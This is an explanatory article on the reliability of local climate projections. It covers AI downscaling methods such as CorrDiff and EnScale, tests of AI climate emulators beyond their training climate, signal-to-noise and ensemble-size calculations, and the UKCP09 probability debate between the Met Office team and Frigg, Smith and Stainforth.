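CorrDiff's advantage over the deterministic network comes from representing uncertainty. The average of its 32 temperature maps had an error of 0.65 °C, no better than the 0.64 °C of the deterministic network's single map. However, the samples resembled each other too closely, so the target value often fell outside their range. Three years of weather around one island cannot show how the method would perform in a warmer climate.

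Climate researchers have also used simulated futures as training data. Lopez-Gomez and colleagues trained a diffusion model to refine 45 km regional simulations to 9 km, using 80 years of simulations driven by one global model and ending in 2094. For 2095–2096, across eight global models, its CRPS was more than 40% lower than that of BCSD, though BCSD gives only a single value, so its score cannot benefit from expressing uncertainty. At Ensenada in Mexico, where coastal cloud strongly affects summer heat, BCSD produced too few hot extremes, while the diffusion model matched the regional simulations well.

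*Machine learning emulation of precipitation from km-scale UK regional climate simulations* (Addison, Kendon and colleagues, 2024) uses 720 simulated years of rain over England and Wales, from periods between 1981 and 2080. Its model, CPMGEM, captured the main features of the projected change in rain but got the size of the change somewhat wrong, even though the training data included future years. In CPMGEM, one diffusion model learns the whole step from coarse weather to fine-scale rain. *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches* (2026) contrasts this with two-stage designs, in which the diffusion model learns only the uncertain part.

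### EnScale

Diffusion models are slow because they need many steps to produce each map. EnScale, developed by Schillinger, Samarin and colleagues (2026), in *EnScale*, produces samples without repeated noise removal. It first corrects the global model's large-scale weather to resemble that of a regional model, then doubles the resolution four times, adding random variation at each stage. Its training minimises the energy score, which extends the CRPS to whole maps:

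energy score = E‖Ŷ − Y‖ − ½ E‖Ŷ − Ŷ′‖.

Y is the regional model's map, Ŷ and Ŷ′ are two random samples from EnScale, and E means the average. The first term penalises samples that are far from the target, and the second rewards samples that differ from each other. For example, if a place is equally likely to get 0 or 10 mm of rain, a model that always gives 5 mm is off by 5 mm and its samples never differ, so it scores 5. A model that gives 0 or 10 mm at random is also off by 5 mm on average, but its samples differ by 5 mm on average, so it scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Lower scores are better, so training favours realistic variety over a blurred average.

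The training data came from eight pairings of three global models with four regional ones over central Europe and covered about 320,000 simulated days between 1971 and 2089. EnScale produces temperature, rain, wind and sunshine together. The next table compares its CRPS with that of other methods for the 2030s, a decade excluded from training. The "similar days" method reuses regional maps from five days with similar large-scale weather. The CorrDiff version draws fresh noise for each day.

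| Quantity | Deterministic network | Similar days | CorrDiff | EnScale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 1.54 | 1.67 | 1.09 | 1.20 |
| Rain (mm per day) | 2.34 | 2.35 | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| Wind (m/s) | 1.18 | 1.14 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Solar radiation (W/m²) | 31.0 | 28.7 | 21.9 | 24.0 |

EnScale was slightly less accurate than CorrDiff but much faster. It trained in 26 hours instead of 216 on the same type of processor, and generated ten versions of a century of data in under two hours instead of 36.

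In EnScale's samples, the highest rainfall on each day's map tended to be too low, while the highest temperature, wind and solar radiation tended to be too high. The basic version treats each day separately, so its temperatures vary too much from one day to the next, which matters for heatwaves. A second version, EnScale-t, also uses the previous day's map and largely fixes this. Between the 2030s and the 2090s, EnScale underestimated warming over land by about 5–10%, although its training data ran until 2089. One possible reason is that its final step cannot produce values outside the range of the training data.

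Schillinger and colleagues also used EnScale to estimate how much a regional model's weather could vary for the same global input. They compared the variance among samples for one regional model with the variance due to differences between two regional models driven by the same global model.

| Quantity | Variance within one regional model | Variance from differences between models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
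| Temperature (°C²) | 4.10 | 0.44 | 9 |
| Rain (mm² per day²) | 27.03 | 1.27 | 21 |
| Wind (m²/s²) | 2.05 | 0.15 | 14 |
| Solar radiation (W²/m⁴) | 1,746 | 303 | 6 |

Most of the variation within a model was in the large-scale weather rather than the fine detail. For temperature, the coarse step accounted for about 16 times as much variance as the later steps. The global model controls the regional model mainly at the edges of the regional model's area, so a single regional run shows only one of many outcomes consistent with the global simulation.

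However, these figures describe individual days. In a 30-year average, most of the daily variation cancels out, while any constant difference between the models remains. The choice of regional model could therefore matter much more for long-term averages than for individual days. EnScale may also make the models look more similar than they are, because it was trained on all of them together.

### Downscaling beyond the training climate

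Rampal and colleagues ran the pseudo-reality test on all 40 methods, which turned weather on a grid of about 200 km into daily maps at 10 km for the Alps, New Zealand and southern Africa. The training data covered only 1961–1980 in one experiment and also included 2080–2099, under high emissions, in the other. The contributors received only the coarse weather for the test years, so they could not tune their methods to the correct 10 km maps.

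In the regional simulations, the hottest day of the year warmed by 2.3 °C in the Alps and New Zealand and by 2.7 °C in southern Africa between 1981–2000 and 2041–2060. Most methods trained only on past data predicted 1.5–2.0 °C of warming. When the training also included the late-century data, most came within 0.1–0.3 °C of the regional model.

Extreme rain was harder to estimate. Rain on the wettest day of the year increased by 7% in the Alps and 18% in both New Zealand and southern Africa, but most methods trained only on past data gave increases of just 2–8%. One gave a decrease of about 2.5% in both New Zealand and southern Africa. Adding future data to the training raised the estimates by about 5 percentage points, but most were still too low.

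Among downscaling methods trained only on historical data, the rankings for temperature changed greatly between the historical and future test periods, so good results for the past did not show which methods would do best in the future.

The second experiment had 40 years of training data instead of 20, which may explain some of its improvement. But a shortage of data alone would not obviously make nearly every method err in the same direction. Real applications are probably harder than this test, because the coarse inputs here came from the regional model itself and matched its fine-scale weather exactly, while inputs from a global model would not.

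Another approach trains an AI regional model to step the weather forward in time, as physical models do. In *AI-Based Regional Emulation for Kilometer-Scale Dynamical Downscaling* (2026), such a model, trained on present-day conditions, ran stably with late-century conditions at its edges. It warmed by 3.04 °C, compared with 3.79 °C in the global model that drove it. This shortfall of about 20% fits the pattern in the benchmark, but physical regional models can also warm less than their driving models, so the comparison can't show whether the AI model failed to extrapolate.

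### AI emulators of the global climate

AI climate emulators simulate the whole atmosphere for decades at a time. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them. Nearly all were trained only on ERA5 data for 1979–2014, and each then simulated 1979–2024 with observed sea temperatures and sea ice. The rules excluded carbon dioxide as an input because a network can use its steady rise to infer the date and memorise when events such as El Niños happened.

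Most of the emulators matched ERA5's average climate better than a conventional model did, though the conventional model had not been fitted to ERA5. The emulators' warming trends differed much more. NeuralGCM, which has a physical core, and three fully data-driven models captured the extra warmth of 2015–2024 fairly well, but ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 underestimated it.

Henn and colleagues also raised all sea temperatures by 2 °C and 4 °C, far outside the training data. No observations exist for such a world, but in physics-based models the land consistently warms more than the sea. NeuralGCM and DLESyM, one of the data-driven models, came fairly close to this result. In ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5, the land cooled, which is physically implausible.

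*Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) compared the emulators with physics-based models that also used observed sea temperatures. The ranges below cover the middle 90% of runs.

| Change from 1981 to 2014 | ERA5 | AI emulators | Physics-based models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land temperature (°C) | +0.96 | −0.28 to +1.18 | +0.63 to +1.06 |
| Strength of a summer wind pattern over the North Atlantic and Europe (m/s) | +3.70 | −0.91 to +2.22 | −0.96 to +1.81 |

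The emulators' estimates of land warming differed from one another over three times as much as those of the physics-based models. Both groups produced a much weaker trend in the wind pattern than the one in ERA5, even though the emulators' training data contained the full trend. The emulators are trained for accuracy over short time steps and the whole globe, so a slow regional change has little influence on their training. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) warns that a smaller short-range forecast error does not guarantee a more accurate response to outside drivers.

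Some emulators matched the record for the wrong reasons. During its training period, cBottle reproduced the quasi-biennial oscillation, the regular reversal of winds high above the equator, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation fell to −0.1 for 2015 to 2024. Most of the emulators also correctly showed the stratosphere cooling, although they had no information about the carbon dioxide and ozone changes that caused it.

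Baxter and colleagues examined one such shortcut in an earlier version of ACE2 that does use carbon dioxide as an input. The model reproduced the observed land warming when carbon dioxide rose, but the warming disappeared when they held carbon dioxide fixed and let sea temperatures rise as observed. Physics-based models with greenhouse gases and other outside drivers fixed still produced about two-thirds of their usual land warming, because warmer seas heat the air that reaches the land. ACE2 had linked the warming to carbon dioxide instead of sea temperatures, so its results could look right when the two rise together, as they did in its training data, but be wrong in a scenario where they do not.

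## How much local detail in a projection can be trusted

Downscaled projections often come as maps with a separate value for every 25 km or 12 km square. A planner can rely more on the value for one square when the forced change there is large compared with natural variability. A finer grid affects the forced change and natural variability differently.

Suppose winter rain in one square varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 25%, and greenhouse gases raise its average by 5% between two 20-year periods. If each winter is independent of the last, natural variability gives the difference between the two averages a standard deviation of

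√(25²/20 + 25²/20) = 25 × √(2/20) ≈ 7.9%.

The signal-to-noise ratio, here the forced change divided by this standard deviation, is 5/7.9, or 0.63. The square has about a 26% chance of getting drier, even though greenhouse gases alone would make it wetter.

### Signal and noise on a finer grid

Suppose this square lies inside a much larger global model box, where average winter rain has a standard deviation of only 20%. Rain in the square follows the box average but also depends on where individual storms pass. If this local variation is independent of the box average and has a standard deviation of 15%, the total standard deviation is √(20² + 15²), or 25%. Moving from the box to the square therefore raises the noise in the 20-year comparison from 6.3% to 7.9% and lowers the ratio from 0.79 to 0.63.

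The extra variability is real, and a good regional model should simulate it. But the driving model still largely sets the forced change, which often stays close to 5%. The finer map therefore shows more detail, but the forced change in each square is smaller relative to the variability.

UK Climate Projections' *Projections from the ensemble of regional climate models* gives an example from a 25 km square near Inverness, Scotland. Summer rain there gradually decreases through the century in the regional model runs, but the year-to-year variation is still larger than the projected change in 2099.

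Local processes can also strengthen the signal. If moist winds rising over a particular slope increased the forced change there from 5% to 8%, the ratio would be 1.0, higher than in the coarse box. In the Alpine experiments described earlier, the coarser models projected a small change in heavy hourly rain over France, and the 3 km models projected a change in the opposite direction.

If temperature falls by 0.65 °C per 100 m of altitude, a warming of 2 °C raises the freezing level by about 300 m. Slopes in that band get rain instead of snow, and they also warm more as they lose snow cover. A coarse model with smoothed mountains may have no land at that height and so miss both effects.

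*UK Climate Projections science report* (Murphy, Sexton and colleagues, 2009), which describes the UKCP09 projections, gives the regional model's results for snow. Under medium emissions, winter snowfall typically decreases by 65–80% over mountains and 80–95% elsewhere by the 2080s. Even if snowfall varied by 60% from year to year, the difference between two 30-year averages would have noise of only about 15%, so the projected decrease would be more than four times the noise. Murphy and colleagues could not give probabilities for snow, and these figures come from one centre's model, so the direction of change is much more certain than its exact size.

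### How many runs a local projection needs

With N runs of one model, the 95% margin of error on the forced change in the rainfall example is 1.96 × 7.9/√N. Reducing it to 2 percentage points takes about 60 runs, compared with 38 for the less noisy global box.

| Runs | 95% margin on the forced change | Typical error in the estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±8.9 points | 50% |
| 12 | ±4.5 points | 21% |
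| 30 | ±2.8 points | 13% |
| 60 | ±2.0 points | 9% |

More model runs do not narrow the range of what may happen. The real world will have only one outcome, which could fall about 15 percentage points either side of the forced change, anywhere from a 10% decrease to a 20% increase. A reservoir manager has to plan for that whole range even after learning the model's forced response exactly.

The last column of the table gives the uncertainty in the noise itself, which is about 1/√[2(N − 1)] for normally distributed results. Small ensembles can therefore misrepresent the range of outcomes. *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events* (Blanusa, López-Zurita and Rasp, 2022) cites earlier work in which ensembles of fewer than 30 runs underestimated variability.

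UKCP09 illustrated natural variability with three runs of one global model, all using the same emissions. Over Birmingham, two runs projected about 30% more rain and the third just over 10%, even though each figure compared 30-year averages. Anyone given only one of these runs could easily have mistaken its result for the change caused by emissions.

Some groups have built large ensembles at regional scale. The ClimEx project, for example, ran a 12 km Canadian regional model inside 50 runs of one global model, for Europe and north-eastern North America. In the rainfall example, 50 runs would give a margin of 2.2 points. But such an ensemble measures the response of only one pair of models, and a different pair could produce a forced change well outside that margin. In 2022, Blanusa and colleagues knew of no large ensemble at the scale of single thunderstorms.

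### Heavy rain and better models

Suppose the forced change in winter rain differs between models with a standard deviation of 4 points. The total uncertainty is then √(7.9² + 4²), or 8.9 points. If better models removed the disagreement entirely, the total uncertainty would fall by 11%, to 7.9 points, and the ratio would rise only from 0.56 to 0.63.

Blanusa and colleagues made this calculation for extreme days across the world. They defined an extreme as a daily rainfall or maximum temperature that each model exceeded about once in ten years during 1995–2014, then counted how often the model exceeded that level in later decades. They used large ensembles from four models, with 10 to 58 runs each, and dropped a fifth model that warmed implausibly fast.

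For heavy rain, internal variability was the largest source of uncertainty in most regions throughout the century, so removing the disagreement between models barely raised the signal-to-noise ratio (the change divided by the total uncertainty). The ratio stayed below 1 in most regions until the 2070s. West Africa was the main exception, partly because one model gave unusual results there, although the pattern remained without that model.

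Better models would help more with extreme heat. In Montreal, disagreement between models made up about 80% of the variance in projections of hot days late in the century, so removing it would cut the uncertainty by more than half.

Heavy rain is hard to project partly because counts of rare events are noisy. If days of heavy rain occur independently, λ times per decade on average, the count has a standard deviation of √λ. When the average rises from one to two per decade, the increase is only 1/√2, or 0.71, of the new standard deviation. The average must reach about 2.6 per decade before the increase exceeds the standard deviation. The standard deviation grows with the average, which fits Blanusa and colleagues' finding that internal variability grew as extremes became more common.

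Blanusa and colleagues concluded that, in most regions, a long record of past observations could describe the future frequency of heavy rain almost as well as the best possible next generation of models. That conclusion is too strong if today's models share an error in the forced change, because the calculation removes disagreement between models but leaves their average response unchanged. They note evidence that coarse models underestimate changes in extremes compared with models that simulate thunderstorms directly. If the true forced change in the rainfall example were 10% instead of 5%, a model that reproduced it would double the ratio to 1.26.

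### Few pairings of global and regional models

A complete regional study would run every regional model inside every global model, several times for each of several emissions scenarios. With ten global models, ten regional models, three scenarios and five runs of each combination, that would take 1,500 simulations. That is too much computing to be feasible, and many global modelling centres don't store the six-hourly data that a regional model needs at its edges. The simulations used to train EnScale covered only eight of twelve possible pairings of global and regional models.

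A small selection of global models tends to give too narrow a range. If the models' forced changes have a standard deviation of 4 points, the gap between the highest and lowest averages about 9 points for five randomly chosen models and about 16 points for 30. A published range of "all model results" therefore depends on how many models the researchers were able to run.

Missing pairings can also shift the average:

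| Change in winter rain | Regional model 1 | Regional model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Global model A | +2% | +6% |
| Global model B | +8% | Not run |

The three available results average 5.3%. Regional model 2 added 4 points to global model A's result. If it did the same for global model B, the missing result would be 12% and the average of all four would be 7%. Statisticians fill such gaps with more elaborate versions of this calculation. They have to assume that a regional model changes every global model's result by a similar amount, and noise in the existing runs carries over into the estimate.

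Relying on a single global model is riskier still. According to a Met Office article published by Tudor Rose, the UK's 2002 projections overestimated reductions in rainfall because their model tended to dry out more than others. RealClimate's *Should regional climate models take the blame?* (2013) advises never using a single global model for regional projections. It suggests complementing regional models with statistical downscaling, which needs less computing, and gives an example from the Arctic islands of Svalbard that used 48 global simulations.

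### Pooling places

Combining many stations may reveal a change that no single station can show. In the rainfall example, each place has a 74% chance of getting wetter, so about 15 of 20 independent places should get wetter, compared with 10 if there were no forced change. Averaging all 20 reduces the noise from 7.9% to 1.8% (7.9/√20), which raises the ratio of forced change to noise from 0.63 to 2.8.

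For winter totals, 20 independent places would have to be spread over a large area. Heavy showers are smaller, so stations can be closer together and still give reasonably independent information. To combine wet and dry places fairly, researchers can measure each against its own climate, for example by counting days with rainfall above a local percentile.

Pooling data from several towns shows that rain has changed across the group, but it can't show which town's rain has changed most. It also works poorly if the forced change is an increase in some places and a decrease in others.

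Averaging the probabilities for separate squares doesn't reliably give the probability for the area they cover. If each of ten squares has a 10% chance of exceeding some rainfall total, the chance that their average rainfall exceeds it depends on how often the squares are wet together. Murphy and colleagues therefore warned UKCP09 users against this, and supplied separate probabilities for 16 administrative regions and 23 river basins.

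### Weighting models by past performance

Another way to narrow the range of a projection is to give more weight to models that reproduce past climate well. This helps if a model's errors in simulating past climate predict its errors in projecting future change, but local trends are often too noisy to show which models are more accurate.

Suppose one model has a forced change of +9% over a past period, another has +1%, and observations show +9%. With noise of 7.9%, the second model is still about 0.6 times as likely as the first to match the observations (exp[−8²/(2 × 7.9²)]). The first model therefore gets less than twice the weight of the second, even though the two have very different implications for a water company.

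Researchers often judge models by average climate instead, which they can measure more precisely. But Racherla and colleagues (2012), discussed on RealClimate, found no strong relationship between a model's skill for average climate and its skill for climate change. Their evidence was limited because they compared two periods of only ten years each. In the rainfall example, noise from natural variability in such a comparison would be 11%, more than twice the forced change, so even a perfect model could have failed to match the observed change.

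Weighting also reduces the amount of independent information. With weights w that add up to 1, the effective number of models is 1/Σw². If one of ten models gets half the weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective number is 3.6. An overconfident choice of weights can therefore narrow the range without making the projection more accurate.

### Storylines

To build storylines, researchers choose a few physically consistent ways the large-scale winds could change, then work out the local consequences of each. This avoids averaging over different circulation changes.

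For example, they might compare many global models and find that winter rain in a region changes by

5% + 3% × s,

where s is how many degrees the storm track moves towards the region. If the storm track could plausibly move 2 degrees either way, one storyline has 11% more rain and the other has 1% less. A water company can test its reservoirs against both. The average of the two, 5%, describes a world in which the storm track stays where it is, and could lead the company to prepare for neither.

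The storyline approach also makes better use of the limited number of regional runs, because researchers can downscale one or two global simulations for each storyline instead of a haphazard selection. The Dutch national scenarios of 2023 include a wetter and a drier variant for each emissions path.

Storylines usually come without probabilities, so the company can't use them to work out how much to spend on avoiding a bad outcome. Each storyline is also still subject to natural variability. A set of storylines can also miss a change that the chosen models do not produce. UK Climate Projections (2010) reports that none of 17 variants of the Met Office's global model had a significant future trend in the North Atlantic Oscillation, while some models from other centres had a positive one. Storylines based only on the Met Office variants would have left out that possibility.

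### The UK's 25 km probabilities

UKCP09, by contrast, attached probabilities to local changes. It covered the UK in 25 km squares, for seven overlapping 30-year periods and three emissions scenarios. The table gives some results for the 2080s under medium emissions, compared with 1961–1990.

| Change | 10% level | Central estimate | 90% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer temperature, parts of southern England | +2.2 °C | +4.2 °C | +6.8 °C |
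| Warmest day of summer, where the central estimate was highest | +0.2 °C | +4.8 °C | +12.3 °C |
| Winter precipitation, where it increased most in the west | +9% | +33% | +70% |
| Summer precipitation, parts of the far south of England | −65% | −40% | −6% |

A 10% level of +9% means that, given the evidence used, there is a 10% probability of a smaller increase or a decrease. These probabilities measure how strongly the available evidence supports each outcome, and new evidence would change them. Murphy and colleagues cautioned that they are not like the probabilities of a dice roll.

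The calculation began with a Met Office global model whose grid boxes were about 300 km wide, so five of them covered the UK's land. Experts gave plausible ranges for 31 uncertain numbers in the model's parameterisations, and the team made 280 runs with different combinations of values. To save computing time, these runs used a simplified ocean 50 m deep with no currents. The team then used a statistical formula called an emulator to estimate what the model would have produced for combinations they had not run, and gave more weight to the combinations whose results best matched past observations.

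Changing these numbers can't correct a fault in the model's basic design. The team therefore wrote the real climate y as

y = f(a*) + ε,

where f(a*) is the model's result with its best possible settings and ε is the remaining error, called the discrepancy. To estimate ε, they treated each of 12 other climate models, one of them also from the Met Office, as if it were the real world. They found four versions of their own model that came closest to it and measured the differences that remained. This gave 48 estimates of the error for each quantity.

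Finally, regional model runs converted the results to 25 km resolution. The team discarded six of the 17 runs because one change to the model's settings had degraded their simulation of storms and rain. Murphy and colleagues described a "cascade of confidence", with moderate confidence at continental scale and less at 25 km, where the results are useful to the extent that they reflect large-scale changes modified by mountains and coasts.

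### Frigg, Smith and Stainforth's objection

Frigg, Smith and Stainforth, of the London School of Economics, argued that the method could not support such detailed probabilities. In *The myopia of imperfect climate models* (2013), they warned that the results could seriously mislead users who based decisions on them. *An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections* (2015) gives their full argument.

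Frigg and colleagues mainly criticised the discrepancy estimate, because comparing models reveals only the errors they do not share. If all 13 models misrepresent the weather patterns that bring European heatwaves, comparing them will not reveal the error. Murphy and colleagues had acknowledged this and called their estimate a likely lower bound. Frigg and colleagues replied that a lower bound is not enough for setting probabilities, and that the whole distribution could be in the wrong place as well as too narrow.

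They also doubted that the model was close enough to reality for a simple correction to work. In an earlier test of 53 versions of the model, the average error across 32 climate variables was between 5 and 8 standard deviations of the observations. This is a weaker argument, because a model with large errors in its average climate can still respond realistically to greenhouse gases.

The choice of starting probabilities raised another problem. The team treated most values within each expert range as equally likely. One uncertain number was the speed at which ice falls out of clouds, but a modeller could equally well specify how long the ice stays in them, which is inversely proportional to the speed. Suppose the speed lies between 0.5 and 2 in some unit. The chance that it is below 1 is 33% if all speeds are equally likely, but 67% if all residence times are. Neither choice is obviously right,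 yet they give more weight to different versions of the model.

Frigg and colleagues also questioned the emulator, which had to cover 31 dimensions with about 300 runs, and how UKCP09 treated starting states. According to its documents, the probabilities include natural variability, but Frigg and colleagues could not find a clear explanation of how.

Downscaling could not correct errors in the global model. In an internal review, the meteorologist Brian Hoskins called the skill of the global model "of over-whelming importance" and gave its limited ability to simulate blocking over Europe as an example. Murphy and colleagues also accept in their own summary that no statistical procedure can compensate for the global model's errors.

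### The replies

UKCP09's developers had tested some of their assumptions. When they widened the expert ranges by 15% and treated all values within them as equally likely, the final probabilities changed only modestly. Frigg and colleagues considered this too mild a test, because it did not include alternatives such as replacing fall speed with residence time.

A check on the discrepancy, the allowance for model error, gave the developers better support. They took the version of the model that best matched past climate and found that its squared errors were, on average, only about 0.3 times as large as expected. The allowance therefore seemed more than sufficient for the past climate variables they tested. They could not run the same check on future changes, where Frigg and colleagues' objection matters most.

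Murphy and colleagues also defended the probabilities by pointing out that planners already rely on uncertain projections of population, technology and the economy. The team believed its climate projections were at least as robust. UK Climate Projections argued that other models were the most defensible guide to the size of the error, unless there was evidence that the climate would change very differently from what models projected.

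An anonymous referee objected that Frigg and colleagues had misrepresented UKCP09, whose documents listed its limitations and did not promise results fit for decisions. Frigg and colleagues replied that the project's worked examples applied the probabilities to overheating buildings, flood management and forestry. They set seven conditions for trusting such projections, including evidence that the models share no known fault and a stated date beyond which the results should not be used.

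Philosophers of science disputed a broader version of the argument. Frigg, Smith and others had claimed that even a small error in a nonlinear model's equations can eventually make the model's probabilities useless, which they called the hawkmoth effect. In *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) argued that most of these claims were overstated because they relied on an analogy with simpler models and ignored important differences. For example, climate projections are not meant to follow the weather from a particular starting state. *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2022) makes a similar case. Frigg and Smith rejected these criticisms in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022) and maintained that errors in a model's structure limit its probability forecasts in principle.

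The objection about shared errors is more persuasive because it has evidence behind it, whereas a limit in principle does not show how large the error is for rainfall in London in the 2080s. Climate models failed to reproduce the increase in summer blocking over Europe, and most have underestimated how fast western Europe's summers have become hotter and drier. UKCP09's wide ranges may still include the right answer, but the 10% and 90% levels are much harder to defend as precise odds.

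BBC News (2009) reported that the independent review found the projections "credible" but raised concerns about untested statistical techniques. One reviewer, Myles Allen of Oxford University, told the BBC that people whose decisions depended on 25 km or 5 km detail "probably shouldn't be making irreversible investment decisions now".

### How UKCP18 presented its results

The UK's next projections, UKCP18, came out in 2018. They used newer models and more emissions scenarios but again gave probabilities on a 25 km grid, so the objection about shared errors still applies to them.

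UKCP18 also gave users much more output directly from climate models, without a probability for each run. It included 28 global simulations on a 60 km grid, 13 of them from other centres' models, and 12 regional simulations on a 12 km grid. In 2019 the Met Office added 12 local simulations on a 2.2 km grid, fine enough to simulate thunderstorms without a deep convection scheme. Each run is one physically consistent possibility, so users can follow the same storm or drought across the whole country, which they can't do with separate probabilities for each grid square.

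The original 12 km and 2.2 km sets each used variants of Met Office models, under high emissions. Their spread combines natural variability with the effects of different model settings, but doesn't include how other centres' models respond. In the rainfall example, 12 runs would leave a margin of 4.5 percentage points around a forced change of 5%, even if every run used identical settings. A user could study these simulations to see how a severe storm might affect one valley, but would need far more evidence to say how much that valley's average rainfall will change.
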